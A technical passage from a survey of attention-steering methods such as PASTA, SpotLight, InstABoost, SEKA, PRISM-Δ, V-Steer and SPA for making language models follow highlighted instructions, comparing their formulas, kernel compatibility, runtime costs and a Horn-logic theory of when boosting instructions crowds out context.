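The denominator is smallest when m_i = t, where it equals 1, and largest when m_i is close to zero, where it approaches 1 + t. For every head that starts below the target, Venkateswaran and Contractor therefore obtain the bound

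$$\frac{t}{1+t} \le m'_i \le t$$

With a target of 0.1, the result lies between 0.091 and 0.1. The shortfall grows with the target. At t = 0.5, a head that starts near zero reaches only 0.33. To hit the target exactly, the software would have to add the difference in log-odds,

$$B = \ln\frac{t}{1-t} - \ln\frac{m_i}{1-m_i}$$

In the example this is 1.69 instead of 1.61.

The software should also skip queries that come before the span. The causal mask stops them from attending to the span, so their attention mass on it, m_i, is zero and ln(t/m_i) is undefined. A fixed bias doesn't have this problem, because masked logits are minus infinity and stay there when a constant is added.

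In Venkateswaran and Contractor's example of the forbidden question about investments, a target of 0.1 was enough for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to avoid the subject and follow another instruction to use the word "blue".

### InstABoost: one constant everywhere

InstABoost has the simplest rule of the three. Guardieiro and colleagues put the instruction at the start of the prompt and add the same constant B to the logits of all the instruction's tokens, for every query in every head and layer. This doesn't require testing individual heads or measuring attention mass first. Because the instruction is at the start of the prompt, an implementer should check that the boosted span excludes the opening marker, which would otherwise absorb much of the boost.

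The user still has to choose B. Guardieiro and colleagues search values of the multiplier M = e^B from 1 (no steering) to 20 (a bias of 3.0). For each task, they pick the M with the highest success rate on held-out validation examples, provided that the answers' average fluency is at least 1. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, grades fluency from 0 to 2, where 1 means somewhat fluent but with noticeable errors.

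This floor rules out settings that produce gibberish, but not settings that produce answers that ignore the question. Guardieiro and colleagues measure relevance separately and do not use it to choose M. If the task is to sound sad, a fluent, sad monologue would therefore count as a success even if the user had asked for a definition of art. InstABoost also needs some data for each task, but trying a range of values for one number takes much less work than testing a thousand heads.

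### Fixed or adaptive, selected heads or all

To help judge the disagreements between the three groups, the next table gives the span's mass after steering for heads that start at different levels. It uses α = 0.01 for PASTA, a target of 0.1 for SpotLight, and M = 10 for InstABoost, which is inside the range searched.

| Mass before steering | PASTA, in a steered head | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|
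| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 67.1% | 9.3% | 16.9% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 10.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 99.0% | 50.0% | 90.9% |

Venkateswaran and Contractor object that a fixed bias ignores how much attention the model already gives the instruction, so it can over-steer a head that already gives it enough. The last row supports this objection, since PASTA raises a head's attention to the instruction from 50% to 99%, leaving almost none for the text the instruction is about. The objection also applies to InstABoost, but less strongly because its bias is smaller.

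SpotLight has the opposite weakness, because it almost removes the differences between heads that start below the target. It multiplies the span's unnormalised mass by 1,000 in a head that starts at 0.01%, and by 5 in a head that starts at 2%, so both end up with about 9%. Some of those heads may give the instruction little attention because their function doesn't depend on it, like the head in Gemma 7B that detects apostrophes. A moderate constant bias keeps the instruction's share in such heads well below its share in the others, which is why Guardieiro and colleagues think that InstABoost doesn't need head selection.

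Guardieiro and colleagues argue that SpotLight guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention and can leave too little for the rest of the prompt. In their example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was told to sound sad and asked to define art, and it wrote only about its sadness when the target was 0.4. The example shows that SpotLight can over-steer, but their explanation doesn't fit the formula. In the heads that SpotLight changes, the target is a maximum, so a target of 0.4 leaves the rest of the prompt at least 60% of each head's attention. Their proof that SpotLight suppresses useful context assumes that the instruction's share of attention after steering is at or above the target. By Venkateswaran and Contractor's bound, this is true only in heads where SpotLight adds no bias. The damage more likely comes from SpotLight pushing hundreds of heads towards the instruction at once, including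 many that had hardly attended to it.

The other dispute is about which heads to steer. Zhang and colleagues argue that steering every head amplifies the highlighted text at the expense of other information the model needs, and that steering unrelated heads disrupts their normal functions. Their evidence comes from a multiplier of 100, five times the largest that Guardieiro and colleagues tried. If a head puts 10% of its attention on the instruction, a multiplier of 100 raises that to 92%, while a multiplier of 20 raises it to 69%. Steering every head could therefore still work with a weaker bias, even though it fails with a very strong one. PASTA can use a strong bias because it steers only a small share of heads, at most 86 of 1,024 (about 8%) in LLaMA-7B.

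Venkateswaran and Contractor reply that information about the instructions is spread across the model, and that users who keep changing their instructions can't repeat the profiling each time. Zhang and colleagues say one profile per model is enough, but their results only partly support this. When the profiling left out the task under test, the heads it selected for GPT-J still worked about as well on pronouns and CounterFact, but far less well on JSON.

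Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, criticise PASTA and SpotLight for keeping their settings fixed while the model writes. SpotLight adjusts its bias, but its target stays the same for every word, and the amount of steering that helps may change from one word to the next. At each step, Kang and Kim's method, DIRECTER, runs the model without steering and then, if more than one word is plausible, with steering. It accepts the steered version only if that version's most likely next word was also reasonably likely without steering, with a probability at least β times that of the most likely unsteered word. If β = 0.5 and the most likely unsteered word has a probability of 60%, the steered choice must have had at least 30% without steering. Otherwise, DIRECTER halves the number of steered layers and tries again, and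 it leaves that word unsteered if no version passes.

This check limits over-steering directly, by testing the output instead of the attention weights. The drawback, by Kang and Kim's description, is that the check rejects the correction when the unsteered model assigns almost all the probability to a word that breaks the instruction. DIRECTER changes keys instead of adding a constant to logits, but the same check can be added to PASTA or SpotLight.

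The following table sets out the three rules with the settings their designers used.

| | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens whose logits change | Unhighlighted tokens | Highlighted tokens | Instruction tokens |
| Number added | ln 0.01 = −4.6 | ln(t/m_i) if m_i < t, otherwise 0 | B = ln M |
| Equivalent multiplier on the span | 100 | t/m_i, with t = 0.1 | 1 to 20, tuned for each task |
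| Heads and layers | Heads chosen by profiling, 25 to 153 in the first experiments | All | All |
| Mass after steering | m_i / (m_i + 0.01(1 − m_i)) | t / (1 + t − m_i) if m_i < t, otherwise m_i | M·m_i / (1 − m_i + M·m_i) |
| Work before first use | Test every head on sample tasks | Choose t | Choose M on validation examples |

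## Editing keys and values instead, and what each method costs to run

PASTA multiplies attention weights after the softmax, so its software needs those weights in memory. Most programs that run language models instead use a fused attention kernel, which is GPU code that computes a head's output without storing the full matrix of attention weights. The best-known example is FlashAttention, from 2022, which loads the keys and values in blocks. For each block, it computes the logits, adds their exponentials to a running total and the weighted values to a running sum, and discards the logits before loading the next block. At the end it divides the sum by the total.

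The memory saving is large for long prompts. With 4,362 tokens, one head's matrix has 19 million entries and takes up 38 megabytes at two bytes per entry. Each layer of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, has 32 heads, so one layer's matrices take up 1.2 gigabytes for one prompt and 12 gigabytes for a batch of ten.

Several newer methods avoid the attention matrix by editing the keys or values that go into the kernel, or the model's output scores. Their designers are only partly right that steering attention directly is incompatible with fused kernels.

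### Passing a bias to a fused kernel

Steering with a constant bias doesn't require storing the full matrix, according to the documentation for PyTorch, the software library behind most of this research. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* states that attention steering does require this, whether it changes the logits or the weights. But PyTorch's standard attention function, *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention*, accepts an optional table of numbers, which it adds to the attention logits. A user can fill the table with B for highlighted tokens and zero for the rest.

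The function raises an error if the user supplies a table and also asks for the built-in causal mask. The table must therefore include minus infinity for every later token, which makes it as large as one head's matrix. If the bias is the same in every head, as in InstABoost, all heads can share one table of 38 megabytes. PASTA's bias differs between heads, so it needs a table for each, and together these tables are as large as the matrices the kernel was meant to avoid. Each fused kernel also accepts only certain inputs, so supplying a table may rule out the fastest kernel.

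A newer PyTorch function removes the need for a table. PyTorch's *torch.nn.attention.flex_attention* (2024) documents a function that lets users write a short rule for changing each logit. This rule would cover both InstABoost and PASTA:

```
def highlight(score, batch, head, q_idx, kv_idx):
    return score + bias[head] * marked[kv_idx]
```

Here `marked` is 1 for highlighted tokens and 0 for others, and `bias` has one number for each head. Every number is B for InstABoost, while for PASTA the number is 4.6 in the chosen heads and 0 elsewhere. According to PyTorch's *FlexAttention*, the post that introduced the function, the kernel computes such additions while it computes attention and runs nearly as fast as handwritten code. One example in the post adds a constant to every logit and then changes it without recompiling.

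PyTorch still labelled the function a prototype in September 2025, but similar features have appeared in other software. Colfax Research shows how to pass the same kind of rule to a newer version of FlashAttention. vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, can run attention through FlexAttention, but that alone doesn't let users supply a bias.

SpotLight is harder to fit into a fused kernel. Its bias, ln(t/m_i), depends on the attention mass m_i, which depends on all of the query's logits, but the rule above receives one logit at a time. This is probably why *PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists SpotLight as incompatible with FlashAttention.

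There is a way round this. FlexAttention can also return the log-sum-exp, which is the logarithm of the softmax's total. The software could compute attention separately over the highlighted tokens and over the others, which gives two outputs, v_H and v_O, and two log-sum-exps, L_H and L_O. The mass before steering is then

$$m = \frac{1}{1+e^{L_O-L_H}}$$

In the four-token example, L_H is 1.31 and L_O is 2.31, which again gives 0.27. The software can then work out SpotLight's new mass m' and combine the two outputs as m'v_H + (1 − m')v_O, without storing the matrix or computing any logit twice. Venkateswaran and Contractor's code doesn't do this, and they acknowledge that it uses more memory and prevents some caching optimisations.

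### SEKA: enlarging part of the key

SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification) edits the key vectors of highlighted tokens without changing the attention calculation. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (ICLR 2026) bases the method on the observation that, in some heads, a token's key moves in a consistent direction when the prompt contains a question that the token answers.

To find that direction, SEKA's designers had GPT-4o write pairs of unrelated sentences, each with a question. One sentence reads "The portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds." They then took the following steps:

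1. Run the model on the sentence alone, then after a question that it answers, then after a question about something else, such as a climate model.
2. Record the key of the answer, "capital", in every head. The question has to come first, because the causal mask stops later text from changing the key.
3. Stack the keys from the sentence alone as the rows of a matrix H, and those from the relevant and irrelevant questions as H⁺ and H⁻. With n samples, compute the cross-covariances Ω⁺ = HᵀH⁺/n and Ω⁻ = HᵀH⁻/n.
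4. Apply a singular value decomposition to each. This writes the matrix as USVᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions and the diagonal of S gives each direction's strength.
5. Keep the strongest directions of Ω⁺ until they account for a chosen share of the total strength, and form the matrix P = UUᵀ from those columns. Multiplying a key by P keeps only the part that lies along those directions.

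When a user highlights a token, the software replaces its key k with

$$k' = k + gPk$$

The edit multiplies the part of the key inside the chosen directions by 1 + g and leaves the rest unchanged. The full version averages two such edits. The second uses the weakest directions of Ω⁻ and has its own gain.

The edit changes the attention logit as follows:

$$\frac{q\cdot k'}{\sqrt d} = \frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt d} + g\,\frac{q\cdot Pk}{\sqrt d}$$

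The added term contains q, so it varies with the query. In the four-token example, the key of "JSON" is (0, 0, 1, 1). If P keeps only the third coordinate and g is 1, the new key is (0, 0, 2, 1). The logit then rises from 1 to 1.5 for the query (1, 1, 1, 1), but falls from 0 to −0.5 for the query (1, 1, −1, 1), so highlighting the token lowers its attention weight in the second case.

Ge and colleagues, whose own method also depends on the query, present this dependence as an advantage because the boost can follow the content of each position. This is plausible, but a key edit doesn't always raise the attention mass, whereas a positive constant does. In validation tests on the pronoun task with Gemma 3 12B, SEKA worked best with a gain of −0.5, which shrinks the supposedly relevant part of the key. Ge and colleagues arrived at −0.3 for the same model and task.

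A key edit can add an exact constant B to the attention scores of highlighted tokens if every query and key gains one coordinate. The new coordinate is √d in every query, B in each highlighted key and zero in every other key. This adds √d · B to the dot product of a query and a highlighted key, which becomes B after the division by √d. SEKA adds no coordinates, so its boost has to go through the existing ones.

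Key editing is also less precise than PASTA about which heads it affects. In many recent models, several query heads share one set of keys. Qwen3-8B has 288 key heads, each shared by four query heads, so editing one key head changes the attention of four heads. SEKA edits only the key heads where the keys from the relevant and irrelevant questions are far enough apart.

### AdaSEKA: choosing the directions for each prompt

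The best directions may depend on the task. AdaSEKA, also from *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, prepares four sets of directions, called experts. Each is learned from 200 samples from a different source: the GPT-4o sentences, CounterFact, Bias in Bios, and HotpotQA, a collection of questions that need facts from several passages.

For a new prompt, AdaSEKA takes the last token's query in each head. To score an expert, it multiplies the query by each of the expert's five strongest directions, weights the results by the directions' strengths and adds them up. It then divides all four experts' scores by the largest absolute score to get their coefficients. For example, scores of 4, 2, −1 and 1 give coefficients of 1, 0.5, −0.25 and 0.25. The matrix in the key edit is the sum of the experts' projections, each multiplied by that expert's coefficient. With AdaSEKA, the user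 tunes two numbers instead of SEKA's four.

The coefficient formula has the weakness that the blend depends partly on signs that the numerical software sets arbitrarily. A singular value decomposition doesn't determine the sign of its directions. If u is a valid column of U, so is −u, provided the matching column of V changes sign too. Flipping u leaves the projection uuᵀ unchanged but reverses the sign of that direction's contribution to the score. This may be one reason the best gain for Gemma 3 12B on CounterFact was −5, while the other four models all did best with +3.

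### PRISM-Δ: using the difference between conditions

SEKA selects strong directions among keys from relevant questions, but these directions can be equally strong when the question is irrelevant. Suppose the keys vary along only two directions, with strengths of 10 and 2 after relevant questions and 10 and 1 after irrelevant ones. If SEKA keeps directions until they cover 80% of the total strength, it keeps only the first, which doesn't distinguish relevant questions from irrelevant ones.

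Ge and colleagues decompose the difference of the two matrices instead:

$$\Omega_\Delta = \Omega^+ - \Omega^- = \frac{H^\top(H^+-H^-)}{n}$$

In the example, the strengths become 0 and 1, so PRISM-Δ keeps the second direction. Ge and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B the top directions of Ω⁺ were often similar across the heads of a layer, with a similarity of up to 0.76 in early layers. The top directions of Ω_Δ differed from head to head almost as much as random directions would. This supports their view that SEKA picks up structure common to many heads.

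They also describe their criterion as provably optimal, but they prove only that the chosen directions capture as much as possible of the difference between the two matrices. This doesn't guarantee that enlarging keys along those directions raises attention to the highlighted text, and the negative gain for Gemma 3 12B suggests that it sometimes doesn't.

PRISM-Δ steers every key head instead of dropping those below a threshold. It measures D, the average distance between a head's keys under relevant and irrelevant questions, and multiplies the gain by

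$$w = \ln\left(1+e^{D-\delta}\right)$$

This function, called softplus, rises smoothly with D. Ge and colleagues say it gives weak heads a reduced weight, but the reduction is small at the values they report. In Qwen3-4B the average D is 0.137, and δ is 0.08 for Bias in Bios. A head with an average D gets a weight of 0.72, one with twice that D gets 0.79, and one whose keys don't respond to the question at all still gets 0.65. PRISM-Δ therefore steers all heads of this model at similar strength. When Ge and colleagues replaced the weights with 1, accuracy fell by about one percentage point, but this also made the steering almost 40% stronger at the same gain, which may explain the fall.

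### Editing values

Enlarging a highlighted token's value vector strengthens its influence without changing where the attention head attends. PRISM-ΔV, a variant of PRISM-Δ, learns a second set of directions from value vectors and edits keys and values together. Ge and colleagues found that keys responded most strongly to relevance in the middle layers, and values in the late layers. They still recommend the key-only version as the default, and suggest PRISM-ΔV when fluent writing matters most.

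V-Steer, the method in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, edits only values and needs no learned directions. It is meant to make system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model, prevail over conflicting requests from users. V-Steer first processes the prompt and finds the most probable next token. In each head, it then compares how much the system prompt and the user's conflicting instruction contribute to that token's score. In heads where the user's instruction contributes more by at least a set margin, it multiplies the system prompt's values by a factor above one and the conflicting instruction's values by a factor below one. It makes this edit once, in the key-value cache, and the kernel then runs as usual.

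The effect of scaling values is close to that of a bias. If the software multiplies the highlighted tokens' values by M, the head's output becomes

$$mM\,v_H + (1-m)\,v_O$$

Scaling the values by M gives an output in the same direction as adding a bias of ln M, but longer by a factor of D = 1 − m + mM, where m is the span's original share of attention. The output is longer because no softmax rescales the weights. In the four-token example with M = 2.72, scaling the values gives (0.73, 0.73) and the bias gives (0.50, 0.50). The unhighlighted text keeps its full contribution, which the V-Steer paper counts as an advantage, but a large factor can make the output far too long. With half the attention on the span and PASTA's multiplier of 100, the output would be 50.5 times as long as under the bias, so value editing needs much smaller factors.

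### Selective Prompt Anchoring: comparing two predictions

Selective Prompt Anchoring (SPA) doesn't touch attention. Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, designed it for models that write programs, after finding that five such models paid less attention to the user's request as the program grew longer. SPA runs the model on the full prompt and again with placeholder tokens in place of the highlighted text, so that the other tokens keep their positions. It works on the output logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, which are separate from attention logits. If f and f_mask are the output logits of the two runs, SPA uses

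$$\omega f + (1-\omega) f_{\text{mask}}$$

With ω = 1 nothing changes, and a larger ω amplifies the effect of the highlighted text. Suppose the request is "count the number of uppercase vowels", with the last two words highlighted, and there are two made-up candidates for the next token. The first starts a list of uppercase vowels and has an output logit of 2.0 with the full prompt and 0.5 with the masked one. The second starts a list of all vowels and has a logit of 2.5 with both prompts. With ω = 1.5, the first token's logit rises to 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 and the second's stays at 2.5, so the model is now more likely to start the list of uppercase vowels than the list of all vowels.

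Coherence boosting uses the same formula, with ω = 1.5 in the "Natasha" example. Its second run omits all distant text, while SPA's omits only the text the user has marked.

Tian and Zhang derive the formula by treating the output logits as a linear function of the highlighted text's influence. The line passes through the two measured points, ω = 0 and ω = 1, and SPA extends it beyond them. How far the line can reasonably be extended depends on the model and task, so they tune ω on a fifth of the tasks in each benchmark. SPA works with any attention kernel and doesn't require choosing attention heads, but it evaluates the model twice for every token.

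### Measured costs

The SEKA paper reports timings for most of these methods on Qwen3-8B with an NVIDIA GH200 GPU. The test used 100 prompts averaging 4,362 tokens, each with 30 passages and a question, and limited answers to 60 tokens. Ge and colleagues timed SEKA and their own method on the same model but with an NVIDIA H20, so the ratios in the following table are easier to compare than the times in seconds.

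| Method | GPU | Seconds per prompt, unsteered | Seconds per prompt, steered | Ratio | Extra peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | GH200 | 0.55 | 1.58 | 2.9 | 23.1 GB (10 prompts at once) |
| SPA | GH200 | 0.55 | 5.87 | 10.7 | 1.0 GB (1 prompt) |
| SEKA | GH200 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 1.05 | 0.03 GB (10 prompts at once) |
| AdaSEKA | GH200 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 1.5 | 15.6 GB (10 prompts at once) |
| SEKA | H20 | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.01 | 0.04 GB |
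| PRISM-Δ | H20 | 1.18 | 1.48 | 1.26 | 0.02 GB |
| PRISM-ΔV | H20 | 1.18 | 1.50 | 1.27 | 0.04 GB |

PASTA's extra 23.1 gigabytes is about what storing two full sets of attention weights, or two sets of per-head tables, would take for one layer and ten prompts. This figure is for the existing code. A FlexAttention version of PASTA would not need to store either, so its overhead might be much closer to SEKA's.

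SPA's ratio overstates how much computing time the method needs. Evaluating the model twice per token should take about twice as long, but the ratio is eleven because SPA's code processes prompts one at a time rather than together. Tian and Zhang describe SPA as needing less computation than PASTA, which contradicts the table. They reduce the computing time by using SPA only when the model's first program fails a test, which works for code but not for most other tasks.

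PRISM-Δ's extra 0.30 seconds also seems avoidable. Its key edit multiplies a vector of 128 numbers by a 128 by 128 matrix in each of 288 key heads. This takes about 4.7 million multiplications per highlighted token, compared with roughly 8 billion per token for the model itself. Ge and colleagues attribute the delay to applying the head weights, but the gain, weight and projection are fixed in advance, so the software could combine them into one matrix before receiving any prompt. AdaSEKA can't do this because it must obtain the last token's query and build new matrices for each prompt.

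Venkateswaran and Contractor timed SpotLight on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, using 100 prompts from each of four datasets, and averaged the times over ten runs. Two of the datasets test instructions about format and wording, and the other two test whether a model refuses harmful requests.

| Dataset | Granite 3.1 8B, unsteered | With SpotLight | Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | With SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
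| IFEval | 4.96 s | 5.27 s (+6%) | 3.70 s | 4.91 s (+33%) |
| ManyIFEval | 4.75 s | 4.90 s (+3%) | 2.99 s | 3.41 s (+14%) |
| CoCoNot | 4.31 s | 5.58 s (+29%) | 3.57 s | 4.27 s (+20%) |
| WildJailbreak | 4.94 s | 6.16 s (+25%) | 3.68 s | 4.18 s (+14%) |

These increases are smaller than PASTA's in the previous table, but the two experiments differ too much to rank the methods. Venkateswaran and Contractor ran one prompt at a time without other optimisations, so the table probably leaves out some of the speed that an optimised model would lose to steering. The times also cover whole answers, and steering changes their length. On the refusal datasets, SpotLight makes the model give the short reply "I cannot answer" more often, so the delay per word may be larger than the table shows. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* reports a slowdown of up to 2.4 times from direct attention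 steering, and almost none from V-Steer once the model has processed the prompt.

Answer length also matters because PASTA, SpotLight and SPA do additional work for every new token. A test with answers of at most 60 tokens includes little of that work. SEKA, PRISM-Δ and V-Steer edit the prompt's keys or values once and leave the results in the cache, so a longer answer requires no further editing.

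SEKA also needs one or two minutes of preparation to select its heads, and PRISM-Δ needs three to eight minutes to compute its projections, compared with about two hours for PASTA's head profiling. Both key-editing methods still need labelled examples to choose the gain. For Qwen3-8B, Ge and colleagues chose a gain of 0.05 for changing pronouns, 0.40 for Bias in Bios and 2.70 for CounterFact, so a user with a new kind of task would have little idea where to start.

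### Models with sliding-window or linear attention

All these methods except SPA assume that a head can attend to the highlighted text. It often can't in layers with sliding-window attention, which many models use in some of their layers to save time and memory. As PyTorch describes it, each token in such a layer attends only to the most recent tokens, for example the last 1,024. The layer masks any instruction further back than that, just as it masks later tokens, so neither a bias nor an edited key or value has any effect there.

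Google's Gemma 3 models have five sliding-window layers for each layer with full attention. In a long conversation that begins with an instruction, steering can act directly on that instruction in only about a sixth of the layers. Ge and colleagues tested PRISM-Δ on Gemma 3 with 30-passage prompts, and accuracy still rose by 5 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter version and 3 for the 12-billion one, even though most of the highlighted passages lay outside the window when the model began to answer.

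Linear attention is a bigger change because a linear layer adds each token to a running summary of fixed size instead of keeping a separate key and value for it. Later queries read only the summary, so a highlighted token has no logit of its own for PASTA, SpotLight or InstABoost to change. Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba released in 2025, uses linear attention in three-quarters of its layers.

The simplest form of linear attention has an exact counterpart to the bias. It replaces e raised to the logit with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a function that makes all entries positive. Multiplying φ(k) by M when a highlighted token is added to the summary multiplies that token's unnormalised weight by M for every later query. The user has to mark the text before the model reads it, because a single token can't be separated from the summary afterwards. Newer linear layers, including Qwen3-Next's, also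 let old content fade or overwrite it, so the boost would weaken as the text continues. SEKA and PRISM-Δ were tested only on Qwen3 and Gemma 3, neither of which has linear layers, so the tests don't show whether steering just the full-attention layers would be enough in a model that mixes both kinds.

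## Theory of when extra attention helps and when it crowds out context

The formula for a span's attention mass shows how far a bias moves attention, but not whether the answer gets better or worse. Guardieiro and colleagues study that question with a simplified transformer in which the instruction and the rest of the prompt compete as two sets of if-then rules. They took this model from *Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with their InstABoost paper.

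### A layer that applies rules

The rules belong to propositional Horn logic, in which every rule has the form "if P and Q, then R". Xue and colleagues illustrate it with recipes from the video game Minecraft. A sheep gives wool, wool gives string, a log gives a stick, and string and a stick together give a fishing rod. A player who starts with a sheep and a log gets wool and a stick in the first step, string in the second and the fishing rod in the third.

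Xue and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can carry out such steps. This small transformer, the reasoner, stores the known facts as a list of ones and zeros and each rule as a row with a condition and a conclusion. In each step it does the following:

1. The head gives a logit of 0 to every rule whose conditions all hold. Any other rule gets −λ for each condition that fails, where λ is a large number.
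2. The softmax then splits nearly all the attention equally among the applicable rules.
3. The head adds their conclusions to the known facts, each multiplied by its attention weight and by a fixed scale μ.
4. The feed-forward network rounds the totals. A fact with a total of at least 2/3 becomes true, and one with at most 1/3 becomes false.

The proof covers prompts only up to a chosen maximum length, because λ and μ have to grow with that length.

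Guardieiro and colleagues divide the rules into instruction rules, which come from the instruction, and competing rules, which come from everything else. In the Winnie example, an instruction rule would be "if the answer is an occupation, write it in JSON". A harmful competing rule would be "if the text is a biography, carry on with it", and a harmless one that the answer needs would be "if the person is Winnie, the occupation is photographer". At a given step, m instruction rules and k competing rules apply. The reasoner also adds a row for each state it has written. These rows count towards k, so k grows as the output gets longer.

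### Three results

With a bias B on the instruction rules, the total before rounding is

$$\tilde{s} = s + \frac{\mu e^B}{me^B+k}\sum_{\text{instruction}}\beta_i + \frac{\mu}{me^B+k}\sum_{\text{competing}}\beta_j + \varepsilon$$

Here, s is the list of known facts, each β is the conclusion of an applicable rule, and ε is a small error from attention to inapplicable rules. Each instruction rule therefore has e^B times the weight of each competing rule.

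The second result concerns competing text that overrides the instruction. Suppose a competing rule has a conclusion of size κ that erases a known fact or inserts one that no rule supports. To succeed, κ must be at least (2/3 − ε)(me^B + k)/μ. Compared with no steering, the bias raises this requirement by the factor

$$\frac{me^B+k}{m+k}$$

The factor lies between 1 and e^B. Blocking the conclusion of an instruction rule instead requires κ ≥ e^B − (1/3 + ε)(me^B + k)/μ. This requirement is the higher one only when each instruction rule adds more than 1 to the total, that is, when μe^B/(me^B + k) > 1.

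The third result gives a condition under which harmless competing rules still work:

$$\frac{\mu}{me^B+k}-\varepsilon \ge \frac{2}{3}$$

If the condition holds at every step, the reasoner correctly applies the instruction together with the harmless context. A larger B makes the left side smaller.

We take m = 2, k = 8 and B = 2, and ignore ε. In the next table, μ is 10, so that every applicable rule contributes exactly 1 without steering.

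| | B = 0 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the two instruction rules | 20% | 64.9% |
| Attention on the eight competing rules | 80% | 35.1% |
| Contribution of one competing rule | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Size needed to erase or insert a fact | 0.67 | 1.52 |
| Size needed to block an instruction rule's conclusion | 0.67 | 6.63 |

With the bias, competing text must be 2.28 times as strong to erase or insert a fact, and the context's share of attention falls by the same factor. The two factors are equal for any m, k and B because the bias protects against harmful rules by weakening every competing rule, including the harmless ones.

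At B = 2, a harmless rule contributes 0.44, which is between the two rounding limits, so the reasoner records the rule's conclusion at about a third of full strength. With these numbers, the condition for harmless context holds up to B = 1.25, and from B = 2.4 a fact that depends on a single context rule disappears. Two context rules with the same conclusion would together contribute 0.88 at B = 2, so repeated information withstands a stronger bias. Guardieiro and colleagues satisfy their condition by choosing μ large enough for the bias. Someone steering a frozen model can't change μ, so the condition limits how large B can be.

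The bias protects facts less in long prompts. With 98 competing rules instead of 8, the same bias raises the strength needed to erase a fact by only 13%. Each of the instruction's rules would contribute 0.66 with the bias, up from 0.10 without it, but that is still just short of the required 2/3.

Another ceiling, at B = λ, matters when no instruction rule applies. If B exceeds λ, an instruction rule with one unmet condition gets a higher logit than the context rules that do apply. A strongly boosted rule about investments could then affect an answer about cooking.

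Guardieiro and colleagues also prove that the bias can't crowd anything out if the user supplies only starting facts and no rules. I would not extend this result to real prompts, because the reasoner in their proof carries known facts forward without using attention. A language model reading Winnie's biography has to get "photographer" from another token through attention, and a bias on the instruction lowers that token's attention weight.

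### The test on a small trained reasoner

Guardieiro and colleagues tested the theory on a reasoner that had learned the task from data, as in *Logicbreaks*, where the learned reasoners were based on GPT-2. They added rows designed to make it forget a fact or ignore a rule, repeated those rows, and varied only B. As B rose, it took more repetitions to cause either failure. A third kind of row was meant to force a chosen set of facts but didn't do so reliably. Repeating it made the outputs depend less and less on the rest of the prompt, and a larger B slowed this too.

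Without the added rows, accuracy fell only from 99.6% at B = 0 to 99.3% at B = 2.5 (a multiplier of 12). Guardieiro and colleagues consider this consistent with their result on harmless context, but it is weak evidence. The task consists of rules and starting facts, so if the bias covered all the rules, the clean prompts contained no harmless competing rules to crowd out. A stronger test would boost half the rules and check whether the reasoner still applied the other half.

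### How well the assumptions fit language models

Horn rules suit instructions such as "if the user asks about investments, decline". Xue and colleagues note that these rules can't directly express "for all" or "there exists", and the rules also fit poorly with matters of degree, such as how sad to sound. Guardieiro and colleagues consider Horn rules sufficient for the simple instructions they tested and leave more general rules to future work.

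Prohibitions are a harder case, because attention may not determine whether the model follows them. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a particular word. In the prompts where most failures occurred, the mention of the forbidden word received 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it complied, and the words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. These figures are averages over attention heads, so they could hide a difference in a few important heads, but they are evidence against the idea that a model breaks such an instruction because it attends to it too little.

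The assumption that attention goes almost entirely to applicable rules, in equal shares, is only partly right. Attention is often concentrated. *A Implies B* (2024) found that the heads in Gemma 2 9B that determine the answer to a logic problem attend strongly to the correct answer's token and little to anything else. But many heads send most of their attention to the first token, which contains no rule. The reasoner also gives every rule the same scale μ, whereas the value vectors in a language model differ in size and relevance.

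The assumption that one layer performs one inference step has the least support. In Gemma 2 9B, the heads that pass on the relevant rule are in layers 20, 23 and 24, and the heads that determine the answer are in layers 28 and 30. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) studied five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and found that in all five, earlier layers match the rules' conditions, later layers select a rule, and even later layers select the premises. A bias in every layer therefore acts several times within one logical step, so a factor derived for a single application, such as 2.28, can't predict the combined effect.

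*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar mechanisms in Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, which suggests that heads specialised for rules are common. But it used short symbolic prompts and analysed only those the models answered correctly, whereas the theory of steering is mainly about failures.

Xue and colleagues offer some evidence that language models represent facts as a list of ones and zeros, like the reasoner does. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Minecraft recipes and trained simple linear classifiers on its hidden states. The classifiers could identify which items the player could make, though less accurately when there were more items. This doesn't show that attention selects rules in the way the theory requires, and Xue and colleagues call the link between their theory and large models "only correlational".

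The theory's most secure predictions depend only on the softmax. A stronger bias always takes more attention away from the context, and a fixed boost has less effect as other text draws attention. The theory also suggests that the model can use the context up to some bias strength but not beyond it, which would explain why answers can lose relevance under strong steering. It can't predict that strength for a particular language model.

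### Crowding out in language models

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* measured the effect of weakening text that contains the question. V-Steer, which edits values, multiplied the system prompt's values by 3.5 in selected heads and the user's by 1 or less. The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on prompts where the user's request contradicts the system prompt.

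| Factor on the user's values | MMLU accuracy | System prompt followed in conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.1% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 64.2% | 42.5% |
| 0.75 | 64.2% | 60.6% |
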